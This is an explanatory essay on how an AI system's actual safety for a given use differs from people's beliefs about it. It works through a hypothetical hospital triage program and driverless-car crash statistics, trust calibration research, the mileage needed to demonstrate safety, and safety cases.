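# The gap between an AI system being safe to deploy and people believing that it is

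## What does it mean for an AI system to be ready, and who has to believe it?

An AI system is ready to deploy for a stated use when its risk in that use is below the level that someone with the authority to decide has set as acceptable. Whether people believe it is ready is a separate matter. Engineers, regulators, buyers and the public rely on test results, certificates, reputation and experience, which can mislead them into using an unsafe system or keeping a safe one out of use. Either mistake can lead to deaths when the system drives a car or triages patients. Schneier (2008) made a similar distinction in *The Difference Between Feeling and Reality in Security*, observing that people can feel secure when they are not, and be secure without feeling it.

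A hypothetical city hospital buys a program to sort patients arriving in its emergency department. The program uses a nurse's notes and the patient's age, pulse, blood pressure and temperature to label each patient urgent or able to wait. A nurse sees the label and can overrule it. About 50,000 adults a year are placed in the waiting group. A few of them actually needed treatment at once, and the hospital's board accepts at most two such missed emergencies per thousand waiting patients. The true rate is one per thousand with the program and three per thousand when nurses work without it. Nobody in the hospital knows these rates exactly, but the staff have estimates, some better than others.

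### Ready for which use, where, and by whose limit

The program is ready by the board's rule. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Under that definition, readiness depends on four things: a system s, a use u, an operating domain d (the conditions for which the makers designed and tested the system) and an acceptance threshold t. The system is ready when risk(s, u, d) < t.

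Changing any one of the four can affect whether the program is ready. Suppose the vendor updates how the program treats missing blood-pressure readings, and missed emergencies rise to four per thousand. The program is no longer ready, even though the hospital and its nurses have not changed. Or the hospital might keep the old version but let it order the queue without a nurse checking. Missed emergencies would then rise to five per thousand, because the nurses had been catching most of the program's errors. A children's clinic might start using the program, which nobody has tested on two-year-olds. Or the board might lower its limit to one missed emergency in two thousand after a public inquiry. The program would then no longer be ready, even though it and its surroundings had not changed and patients were no worse off.

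In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) discuss a similar system, which predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. The claim that it is safe may be true in one hospital with trained staff but false in another, or become false in the first hospital once untrained staff use it. They imagine a version trained on data from patients in London and then used in Tokyo. It might perform as well there, or it might systematically misjudge patients because they differ from those in the training data.

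An average can hide differences in a program's readiness for different groups of patients in the same hospital. If one waiting patient in ten is over eighty, and the program misses 5.5 emergencies per thousand in that group and 0.5 per thousand among everyone else, the overall rate is still one per thousand. The program is then ready for the hospital's adults as a whole, but far from ready for those over eighty. Habli judges whether a risk is acceptable by asking "to whom and given what else", and the second part matters as much as the first. Here it includes the three emergencies per thousand that nurses miss on their own. A program that missed 2.5 per thousand would exceed the board's limit but still leave patients better off than before.

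Kaas and Habli distinguish setting the threshold for readiness, which is a value judgement, from establishing whether a system meets it, which is a factual question. Habli's later paper is more sceptical and calls risk a social construct that analysts cannot simply discover and calculate. That is persuasive about the choice of harms, since somebody has to decide whether three hours of needless pain counts as a harm alongside a missed heart attack. But once the board has decided, the number of endangered patients whom the program labels able to wait does not depend on anyone's opinion of the program. People can be wrong about that number, so they can also be wrong about whether the program is ready.

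The definition is harder to apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Their developers often avoid naming a specific purpose or setting, as Habli notes, which leaves two of the four terms unspecified. Such a model can be ready only for particular uses. It may be ready to draft discharge letters but not to triage patients. Policy writers also use "readiness" in an unrelated sense. In *Ready for What?*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2026) asked 982 people to rate "readiness" for various AI and robotics challenges, meaning how well prepared a community is and what resources it has.

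### Right, wrong, and right by luck

Perceived readiness is what a given person or body believes about a system's readiness. If the hospital acts on its belief, and 50,000 patients a year wait either way, the invented numbers give four outcomes:

| | The hospital believes the program is ready | The hospital believes it is not |
|---|---|---|
| The program is ready (1 miss per thousand) | The program runs; about 50 missed emergencies a year | Unwarranted doubt: the program stays off; about 150 |
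| The program is not ready (4 per thousand) | False confidence: the program runs; about 200 | The program stays off; about 150 |

In this example, unwarranted doubt leads to a hundred missed emergencies a year and false confidence leads to fifty, though other rates would reverse the order. People have long made both errors with older machinery. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of the later research builds on, describes how the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The review also describes paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) draws on history, though not on a count of cases, to argue that a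 technology's actual safety and the public's confidence in it are rarely well aligned. It adds that rejecting a safe system can itself do harm in medicine.

*Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) uses a similar four-way layout, with warranted and unwarranted trust in one row and warranted and unwarranted distrust in the other, and acknowledges that the model could be called over-simplified. This kind of layout cannot show why a person believes what they do.

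Suppose the head of the emergency department is sure that the program is ready because the screen is clean, the vendor is well known, and the demonstration went smoothly. The belief is true, so the hospital is in the best cell of the table. Then the vendor's update raises missed emergencies from one to four per thousand. The belief is now false, but the head of department still holds it because none of the reasons behind it have changed.

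A colleague holds the same belief for another reason. She reviews the record of every waiting patient whose condition worsened and counts the missed emergencies. Her count rises after the update, but the rise takes time to become clear. With about a thousand waiting patients a week, she should expect roughly one miss a week from the old version and four from the new, and a week with exactly two is nearly as likely under either. Over ten weeks she would expect about ten misses from the old version and about forty from the new, and chance no longer explains the difference. Her belief is warranted, meaning that she holds it because of evidence that would have looked different had the system been unsafe. Such evidence takes time to accumulate, and patients bear the risk in the meantime.

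The philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that a person can have a justified belief that is true only by chance, as the head of department does. Kaas and Habli apply this problem to safety claims, and their answer is that the belief must come from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, such as reading and understanding the results of safety tests. They also insist that such knowledge is fallible, so a warranted belief can be false. After an unlucky run of quiet weeks, the colleague could still believe the program was safe when it had become dangerous, through no fault of her own. An unwarranted belief can also be true, and *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes a similar point about trust, that not all appropriate trust needs to be warranted.

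### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most research on these beliefs uses the term "trust". It usually treats trustworthiness as a property of the system, trust as a person's attitude towards it, and reliance as what the person does. Lee and See describe a sequence in which beliefs about a machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

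Circumstances often keep people from acting on what they believe about a system. A nurse may trust the triage program but ignore it because the terminal is at the far end of the room, or distrust it but follow it because forty people are waiting. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) lists time pressure and social conformity among the things that can be mistaken for trust, and notes that people who trust a system may still do the job themselves when the stakes are high. A log of how often nurses overrule the program is therefore weak evidence of what they believe about it. The paper also separates perceived trustworthiness from trust, which is useful here because some of the people whose beliefs count, such as certifiers, can judge the program safe without ever depending on it.

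Lee and See are best known for their account of calibrated trust, in which a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level leads to misuse, and trust below it leads to disuse. They add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust varies with capability. When it is poor, a large drop in capability produces only a small drop in trust. Specificity is whether trust attaches to particular functions and moments or to the machine as a whole. A nurse whose trust suits the triage program's rate of one missed emergency per thousand is well calibrated overall. If she trusts it equally for patients over eighty, among whom it misses 5.5 per thousand, her trust is too coarse for the ward she works on.

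In this account, trust can rest on three kinds of information. Performance is what the automation does, process is how it works, and purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as they intended. For the nurse, performance would be the program's record of missed emergencies, process would be how it weighs a fast pulse against a normal temperature, and purpose would be whether the vendor designed it for triage or adapted it from a product that forecasts bed demand. Lee and See report that trust based on several of these tends to be sturdier than trust based on only one.

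However, calibration requires only that trust match the system's ability, and the match can be accidental, as the head of department's was on the day before the update. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, ask what causes the trust. They first require a stated "contract", the particular behaviour that a person trusts the system to deliver in a particular context. A nurse may trust the program to catch heart attacks but not strokes, so asking whether she trusts "the program" is too vague. On their definition, trust in a contract is warranted if it is caused by the system's ability to keep that contract. The test is an intervention: if changing the ability would change the trust, the trust is warranted.

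Jacovi and colleagues give an example close to the hospital's. A polished interface and an accurate model tend to occur together because a large budget pays for both. People who trust a model because its interface is polished will often be right, but their trust wouldn't change if the model's accuracy did. The paper also cites a case in which an interface made doctors more confident in a tool but not significantly more accurate. Jacovi and colleagues accept that, odd as it sounds, a trustworthy model can attract unwarranted trust, and nothing will show that the trust is unwarranted as long as the model stays good.

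The definition yields a procedure: measure trust, change the system's actual capability, and measure trust again. The hospital could do this with simulated patients, asking nurses before and after a version change how willing they are to leave a waiting patient unexamined. A vendor's update also changes the system's capability, but it does so on real patients, and usually nobody measures trust before or after.

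The triage case also shows a weakness in the definition. If the program began to label everyone able to wait, every nurse would notice within the hour, so on a generous reading of the definition almost all trust is warranted. But a nurse who handles 2,500 waiting patients a year would meet two or three missed emergencies with the old version and ten with the update, and she would often never hear of them, because by then the patient is on a ward or at home. Her trust would respond to a collapse but hardly at all to a fourfold rise in misses. Warrant therefore comes in degrees, and one has to specify how large a change the trust should respond to. Jacovi and colleagues' procedure allows for this because it measures how much trust changes.

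Warranted trust can also be miscalibrated. Suppose a nurse's trust rises and falls with the program's record but is always too high. Her trust passes the causal test because the program's ability causes it, but she still leaves too many patients unexamined. The hospital needs her trust to match the program's ability and to fall if the program gets worse.

To find out whether it has that, the hospital would have to measure both the program and people's beliefs about it. Researchers seldom measure both, at least in papers at AIES and FAccT, two of the main conferences on AI ethics. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) screened 235 papers from these conferences that mention trustworthiness and kept 43 that contribute to understanding it. They conclude that the field confuses measuring trust, which is a state of mind, with measuring trustworthiness. They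 don't count the papers that measured both, but their list of methods includes no paper under both technical measures, such as precision, and users' ratings, reliance or interviews. They found no explicit attempt to verify or validate the measure in 34 of the 43 papers. Safety appeared as a dimension of trustworthiness in three papers, and transparency in 21.

The finding covers two venues and one keyword. Older studies of industrial automation, some of which Lee and See review, did vary a machine's capability and measure how trust changed in response. Comparing a system's performance with people's trust in it is also hard because, as Mehrotra and colleagues point out, the two have no common scale. For example, a program's performance might be measured in missed emergencies per thousand, while a nurse rates its trustworthiness five out of seven. Asking the nurse how many emergencies per thousand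 she thinks it misses would put both on one scale, but it would leave out everything else that trust involves.

### Who has to believe it

So far the hospital has represented everyone involved with the triage program. In practice, many people handle the program, and they make different decisions based on different knowledge. The vendor is the developer, which builds the system, and the hospital is the deployer, which puts it to use.

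| Who | What they can observe | What their belief controls |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers at the vendor | Code, training data, failed tests, errors by patient group; little of the ward | Whether to call a version finished or raise an alarm |
| Managers at the vendor | The engineers' summaries, customer complaints, deadlines, sales | Whether to release the program and its updates |
| Certifier | The documents and test results for one version, and the vendor's working methods | Whether to attest that the program or its maker meets a standard |
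| Regulator | The vendor's application, and incident reports from many hospitals | Whether to permit, restrict or withdraw it |
| Insurer | Past claims, which for a new product are few, and the certificate | Whether to cover the vendor or hospital, and at what price |
| Buyer (the hospital) | Sales material, the certificate, other hospitals' opinions, a local trial if it runs one | Whether to buy, and for which patients and shifts to switch it on |
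| Users (the nurses) | Each label next to each patient; seldom what became of the patient | Whether to follow or overrule a label |
| Patients | The length of their wait; often not that a program had any part in it | Whether to complain, sue or go elsewhere, mostly afterwards |

Each row has its own gap, and the gaps can differ in direction. The engineers may doubt an update that the managers think is fine. A regulator may be rightly satisfied with a program that nurses overrule out of habit, and then the hospital pays for a ready system but gets little from it. "The public does not trust the program" and "the hospital should not have bought it" are claims about different rows, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

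Research on trust has focused on some groups more than others. Of the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, 20 examined trust among users, 12 among citizens, four among developers, three among designers, and two each among practitioners and public administrators. Insurers and certifiers are not on the list, though their beliefs help determine whether a product reaches a hospital.

Much of what people in one row know comes from the people in another. According to Schlicker and colleagues, people can't observe a system's trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues. The accuracy of the inference depends on whether relevant cues are available and whether people notice them and use them well. One party's judgment then becomes a cue for the next. For example, a certifier relies on the engineers' test report, and a hospital relies on the certificate when deciding whether to buy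 the system. Jacovi and colleagues call this trust by proxy. They caution that the expert who vouches for a system may not be exposed to its risks, and that testing the system can't show whether to trust the expert.

Some of the information needed to judge whether a system is safe gets lost before it reaches the people who need it. Kaas and Habli describe one developer telling another that a network is safe to deploy because it scores 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That may be enough for a colleague on the same project, but a clinician would need to know what the score measures and how it relates to safe operation. The score also doesn't show how many emergencies per thousand the program will miss. Deployers of general-purpose models are in a worse position because, according to Habli, they often lack the access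 to the model and its data needed to judge how likely harm is. Sellers have little reason to provide the missing information. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that a vendor whose customers trust a product too much would have to publicise its weaknesses to correct that trust, and would lose sales as a result.

Patients have the most to lose and the fewest cues about whether a system is safe. Habli argues that they, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, should help decide which risks are acceptable. An unconscious patient who arrives by ambulance can't take part in that decision and depends entirely on what the hospital and the regulator believe.

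When several parties must approve a program, how much they rely on each other's verdicts affects whether they are more likely to approve an unready program or block a ready one. Suppose the vendor's managers, the certifier, the regulator and the hospital must all say yes before the program runs, and each approves 20% of unready programs and rejects 10% of ready ones. If they judge independently, an unready program gets past all four about once in 600 attempts (0.2 to the fourth power), but at least one of them blocks a ready program about a third of the time (1 minus 0.9 to the fourth power). If three of them adopt the fourth's verdict, an unready program gets through 20% of the time and a ready one is blocked only 10% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real parties fall somewhere between the two extremes, since they make their own judgements but often start from the same file of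 evidence, which the vendor wrote.

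## How much evidence shows that a system is safe enough?

The hospital's board set a limit of two missed emergencies per thousand waiting patients, so people could ask whether the triage program met it. Driverless cars have no agreed limit, and developers, regulators and critics do not even agree on what kind to use. That choice affects how much evidence it takes to show that a car is within the limit.

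### Safer than whom?

The simplest limit is the average human driver's harm per mile, which depends on where people drive. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes human benchmarks for the streets it serves, which range from 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A car with three injury crashes per million miles would be safer than the average driver in San Francisco but more dangerous than the average driver in Phoenix.

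The average also includes people who are drunk, half asleep or looking at a phone. A stricter limit would require a car to be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver, a phrase used in Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, cites federal figures in which alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes in the United States. If we assume, for illustration, that drunk drivers cover 2% of all miles, the death rate for everyone else would be about 0.6 times the overall rate. The true share is unknown because nobody records the miles that drunk drivers cover without crashing. In testing, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the hazard, but for real crashes it has to use the whole driving population as the comparison, because nobody knows how many miles such attentive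 people drive.

British safety law largely requires whoever creates a risk to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable, regardless of how the system compares with humans. This means adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it prevents. The triage program comfortably meets the board's limit, with one missed emergency per thousand. But if a week of programming would halve that number, the program fails the British test until the vendor does the work. To show that the program passes, the vendor would need to list the safeguards it considered, what each would cost, and why it rejected some of them.

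Car makers mostly work to "absence of unreasonable risk", which is how ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for electronic systems, defines safety. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the circumstances, and the developer has to turn that into measurable criteria. Waymo lists hazards, sets acceptance criteria, and checks each new software release against them before the release carries passengers. Its vehicles have had about four-fifths fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but Waymo treats this record as a later check on the process, not as a definition of reasonable safety. With this approach, a developer can deal with a hazard before it hurts anyone. However, the developer also writes the criteria, and an outsider who doubts them has little information with which to judge them.

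### The case against an average alone

Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks it is valid to compare robotaxis with human drivers, but not to decide whether they are safe enough from net statistics alone. A fleet can do well overall and still behave in a way that no one would accept from a human driver, especially around children. He expects people to judge robotaxis one incident at a time.

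For example, after a software release, some of Waymo's cars stopped for school buses in the autumn of 2025 and then drove on while the red lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator. There were no collisions, so the fault did not appear in the injury statistics. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers illegally pass stopped school buses and still decided on a recall.

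A fall in total road deaths can hide a rise among pedestrians, just as the triage program's average hid its poor record with patients over eighty. A city might have 100 road deaths a year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot. If driverless cars cut the deaths in cars to 20 but doubled those on foot to 40, the total would fall by 40%, but pedestrians would have good reason to object.

Koopman concedes that judging by incidents is not the best rule on purely utilitarian grounds. One horrifying crash could keep a car that halves road deaths out of use. A limit on the average, combined with separate limits for pedestrians and for specific behaviour such as passing school buses, would avoid that problem and still meet most of the objection to relying on the average alone. But it would require more evidence, because each category contains fewer events.

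### What a clean record rules out

A developer that has had no accidents still has to work out how strong that evidence of safety is. Let λ be the true rate of some event per mile, and assume that the rate is the same on every mile and that what happens on one mile doesn't affect another. The chance of driving n miles without the event is (1 − λ)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−λn) when λ is small. Setting this chance to 5% gives e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/n, or about 3/n.

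If the failure rate were above 3/n, a test of n trials would finish without a failure less than 5% of the time, so 3/n is called the 95% upper limit. The true rate could be far lower, so 3/n should not be read as an estimate of it. The probability that the true rate is below 3/n is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what one had reason to believe before the test.

In July 2026 Tesla's vice president of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, told investors that the company's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car and with "zero notable incidents", according to Fox Business' *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. If that means no injury crashes, the upper limit is 3/380,000, or about 7.9 injury crashes per million miles. The human benchmark across the areas where Waymo drives is 3.77, so the record is compatible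 with an injury crash rate twice that of the average human driver.

At the benchmark rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, a driver would expect 3.77 × 0.38 = 1.43 injury crashes over Tesla's 380,000 miles, and the chance of having none would be e^(−1.43) = 24%. The chance is 29% with Waymo's benchmark for Austin alone, where Tesla's service began, and 78% for a car with Waymo's own rate of 0.67 per million miles. Tesla's record is about three times as likely from a car as safe as Waymo's as from an average human driver, which is weak evidence that Tesla's cars are as safe as Waymo's. Tesla would need about 800,000 miles without an injury crash to show at the 95% confidence level that its rate is below the benchmark.

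Even this assumes that an injury crash would count as "notable", a word Tesla did not define. Elluswamy described the reported incidents as "other actors impacting us when we were stationary". Waymo's comparison and its human benchmark count crashes regardless of who was at fault, so a passenger hurt when another driver hits a stationary Tesla would count under both. Leaving such crashes out for Tesla but not for human drivers would make Tesla look safer than it is.

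The choice of miles also matters. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that the 380,000 miles were part of 2.5 million that paying customers had travelled in Tesla's robotaxis, the rest with a monitor in the car. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles in Austin up to mid-January, or one every 57,000 miles. At that rate, 380,000 miles would bring six or seven crashes. Many crashes that companies must report are minor, so six or seven could happen without any injuries, and the significance of the record would then depend on which ones Tesla considers notable. Outsiders cannot easily check the distance either. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American road-safety institute IIHS, notes that companies have to report their crashes to the government but not their miles.

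### Why deaths take so many more miles

Fatal crashes are much rarer than crashes that cause injuries, so it takes far longer to estimate how often they happen. Kalra and Paddock used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far driverless cars would have to drive to support various claims about their safety with 95% confidence. They converted the distances into time by assuming a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

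| What the driving has to show | Miles | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|
| The death rate is no higher than the human rate, if nobody dies during the test | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| The death rate to within 20%, if it is about the same as the human rate | 8.8 billion | 400 years |
| The death rate is below the human rate, if it is in fact 20% lower, with an even chance of detecting this | 5 billion | 225 years |
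| The same, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | about 500 years |
| The death rate is below the human rate, if it is in fact 5% lower, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 215 billion | nearly 10,000 years |

The 275 million comes from the zero-failure formula, 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. The numbers lower down are larger because they come from a test that compares two similar rates. If the human rate is H and the car's true rate is λ, the distance needed for an 80% chance of success is λ × (1.645 + 0.842)² / (H − λ)². Because the gap between the rates is squared in the denominator, shrinking it from 20% to 5% of H multiplies the distance by about 19.

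Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not use test driving before release to establish their cars' safety in terms of deaths. They considered a fleet of 100 cars, larger than any they knew of. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, less than four million short of the distance in the first row of the table. If none of its cars had been in a fatal crash, that would be almost enough to show a death rate no higher than the 2013 average.

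Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes, however. In January 2025 a speeding vehicle hit six vehicles at a traffic light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a passenger in one of them. The Waymo was stationary, according to its crash report to NHTSA (2025). Shaban, reporting for NBC Bay Area, described the crash as the first fatal US collision to involve a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025 a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, according to the report to NHTSA. The motorcyclist died. Police said that a second car was also involved and that its driver fled (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Waymo involved in deadly Tempe crash, PD says*). A third death came in August, after the June figures, when another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo involved in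 a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*).

These deaths belong in the comparison even though nobody has blamed Waymo for them, because the figure of 1.09 also includes people who died in crashes where the driver was blameless. Counting only the deaths that Waymo caused would mean comparing them with only the deaths that human drivers caused. That figure is lower, so it would take more miles to show that Waymo beats it.

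The zero-failure formula no longer applies after two fatal crashes. The equivalent upper limit on the fatal crash rate is about 6.3 divided by the miles driven, because an average of 6.3 crashes would produce two or fewer only 5% of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, the limit is 2.3 per 100 million, about twice the human rate. Waymo would need a total of about 580 million miles, with no further fatal crash, to bring the limit down to the human rate of 1.09. Waymo's figures imply three crashes that caused a serious injury or a death by June 2026, so there may have been a third fatal crash. The figures exclude any case for which Waymo was still waiting for the police report.

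Waymo says it has not driven enough in the areas where it operates to detect a statistically significant difference in deaths, and it reports deaths together with serious injuries. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison would take around two billion miles of driving (Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

Zipper also quotes Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley researcher who calculated Waymo's death rate when it had driven 127 million miles. He found one death per 64 million miles, worse than the American average of one per 80 million. The same two crashes over 271.3 million miles would give one death per 136 million, better than average, so the comparison can reverse within months when there are this few deaths. The two rates are also not quite comparable. The national rate is total deaths divided by the miles driven by all vehicles, whereas Raifman's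 counts a death in full for Waymo whenever one of its cars is involved. The San Francisco crash involved seven vehicles and killed one person, so if each vehicle had belonged to a different fleet, Raifman's method would have counted one death for each of the seven fleets.

### One failure in a billion hours

Safety requirements are stricter in aviation than on the roads. Regulators expect the maker of a large airliner to show that any one type of catastrophic failure will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the zero-failure formula, a test would need three billion flight hours without such a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night about 340 years.

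Two papers from 1993 showed that developers cannot avoid this problem by testing software more cleverly. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined the option of running several separately written programs so that the others can outvote one that fails. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they will fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. Confirming the 100,000-hour rate takes 300,000 hours of testing per program, or about a year on 34 test rigs. But the calculation assumes independence, and in a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed together more often than independent programs would, apparently because programmers find the same parts of a problem hard. To show that two programs almost never fail together, a developer would have to test them together, which again takes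 billions of hours.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a rational person should believe after a successful test. Someone who starts by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, and then sees T hours without a failure, should put the chance of no failure in the next t hours at T/(T + t). That chance is one half when t equals T, so a year without a failure gives only even odds of a second failure-free year, and about one chance in 114,000 of a billion failure-free hours.

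Unlike that person, real developers know something about the software before testing it. They may have analysed the design, proved parts of it correct, run simulations, or operated an earlier version for years. Bayesian methods combine such prior evidence with the test results, but they ordinarily require the assessor to give a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. In 2011 Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues set out a much less demanding method, conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao, Strigini and colleagues applied to driverless cars in 2019. The assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method finds the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them.

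For example, an assessor might be 90% confident, before any driving, that a car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. Nothing more is known about the remaining 10%. The worst case puts all of that doubt just above the human rate, because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to expose by driving. It also puts the assessor's 90% at exactly a tenth of the human rate, the top of the range allowed. Call the stated confidence θ, the human rate b and the lower rate ε. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is no more dangerous than a human are at least

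θ/(1 − θ) × e^((b − ε)n).

Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. If the assessor's odds start at 9 to 1, the car must drive about 76 million miles without a death to reach that level, instead of the 275 million the ordinary formula requires. An assessor who starts at even odds would need 300 million, so prior evidence this weak does not reduce the mileage needed.

This is a fair reply to the claim that only vast mileage can justify confidence, but it depends on what supports the 90%. The conclusion is warranted if that number rests on a proof about the braking software and years of experience with a similar system, but if it rests on an impressive demonstration, the calculation makes false confidence look precise. Even with prior evidence, testing cannot show that a system meets aviation's target of at most one failure in a billion hours. An assessor who is 90% confident that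 failures occur at most once in ten billion hours would still need 830 million failure-free hours to be 95% confident that the system meets the target, so nearly all the confidence in an airliner has to come from sources other than test hours.

### When past miles stop counting

All these calculations assume that the tested system is the one people will use, that they will use it in the same conditions, and that each mile is an independent trial. For driverless cars, each assumption often fails.

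Developers keep changing the software. Koopman has suggested that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, since a bad release could make a safe car dangerous overnight. Waymo's cars, for example, already had features meant to keep them from blocking school buses, but the school-bus fault appeared only with a release dated August 20, 2025, which changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The millions of miles driven before that date showed no sign of it. Waymo widely deployed the release in mid-September, knew of a first incident on September 22, and began installing a correction on November 5.

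Waymo's published comparison pools data from all its releases. The company argues that researchers have long done the same for features such as automatic braking, that recent miles make up most of the total, and that splitting the data would leave too little in each part to detect anything. The last point is right and is a serious limitation. Waymo's total grew by about 50 million miles between March and June 2026, or four million a week. At that pace, a release that lasts eleven weeks covers about 43 million miles, many times what is needed to check injury crashes. Reaching 275 million miles would take 70 weeks.

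Discarding all the miles driven before an update would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged. How much of the old record still counts as evidence depends on what the developer changed, and someone has to justify that judgment for each release. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that most safety standards already require manufacturers to retest and recertify a system after changes, and that these rules will have to expand to cover updates to machine-learning models.

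A new operating domain causes the same problem even when the software hasn't changed. Waymo's figures exclude freeways, and its cities get little or no snow, so its 271.3 million miles provide almost no direct evidence about driving in a blizzard. Tesla's 380,000 miles covered six cities, but nearly all the evidence came from four of them, because the company had opened Orlando and Tampa only the day before it announced the figure.

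The cars in a fleet share their software, so it is wrong to assume that their miles are separate trials. One human driver falling asleep doesn't make the others fall asleep, but the school-bus fault was in all 3,067 of Waymo's vehicles at once. Zipper describes a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 during which many Waymos stopped where they were and blocked major intersections across the city.

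For failures like these, the number of days matters more than the number of miles. A thousand cars that each drive 100 miles on a Tuesday add 100,000 miles to the record, but only one day of weather and electricity grid conditions. The zero-failure formula therefore applies to days. Showing that a dangerous condition affects a whole city on no more than one day in a thousand takes about 3,000 days without a failure, or eight years. Putting more cars on the same streets does not shorten that time. Operating in many cities would help, provided that they don't all have the same trouble on the same day.

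### Joining the evidence in a safety case

No single test can show that a system is safe, so developers combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Kaas and Habli trace the practice to industries such as railways and petrochemicals, where major accidents had shown that firms could comply with detailed rules without understanding their own risks. In a safety case, the developer has to explain why the system is safe, and others can inspect the reasons.

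In the triage example, the hospital begins with a precise claim: this version of the program, used for adults in this department with a nurse checking every label, will lead to no more than two missed emergencies per thousand waiting patients. It then splits the claim into smaller ones that together would make it true, finds evidence for each, and writes down what could make each one false.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What could make it false |
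|---|---|---|
| Without a nurse, the program would miss at most 6 emergencies per thousand | A run on the records of 20,000 past waiting patients, with 100 misses | The records omit patients who went home and died there |
| Nurses catch at least three in four of the program's misses | Simulated shifts with actors as patients | The simulated queue is short, and the nurses know that someone is watching |
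| Next year's patients will resemble past ones | Five years of admissions data | An epidemic, or a nearby hospital closing |
| The vendor will not change the program without a new test | A clause in the contract | The vendor regards a change as too small to mention |

The miss rate in the test is 5 per thousand, and the 6 in the first row is its 95% upper limit. If nurses catch three quarters of those 6 misses, 1.5 per thousand remain, within the board's limit of 2. The weak point is the share that nurses catch. If they catch only half on a crowded winter night, 3 per thousand could get through, and the program is not ready for winter nights. Testing the program on another 20,000 records wouldn't show how many misses nurses catch, but watching some busy shifts would.

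The doubts about each piece of evidence remain when the pieces are combined. If the hospital is 95% confident of each of the four claims, and the doubts are independent, it can be only 81% confident that all four are true. With ten such claims, the figure falls to 60%. A long safety case can therefore support its conclusion less well than a short one, even if all its evidence is good. The doubts may also share a source. If two tests rely on the same incomplete records, for example, the second adds less than it seems to.

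Waymo's evidence includes reconstructions of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. In simulation, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This helps because deaths are too rare to count. But human crashes include only the mistakes that humans make. Zipper's examples of robotaxi errors include driving into flood water and through an active crime scene, which reconstructions of human crashes are unlikely to test for.

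The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. Leveson, an MIT engineer who has studied accidents for decades, argued in 2011 that asking a team to show that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence for what one already believes. The team collects passing results and may never think to run a test that the system would fail.

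The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. It had a recent safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people responsible for the safety case had treated it as paperwork. They assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown successfully for some thirty years, did not test that assumption, and missed the fire hazard that probably destroyed it.

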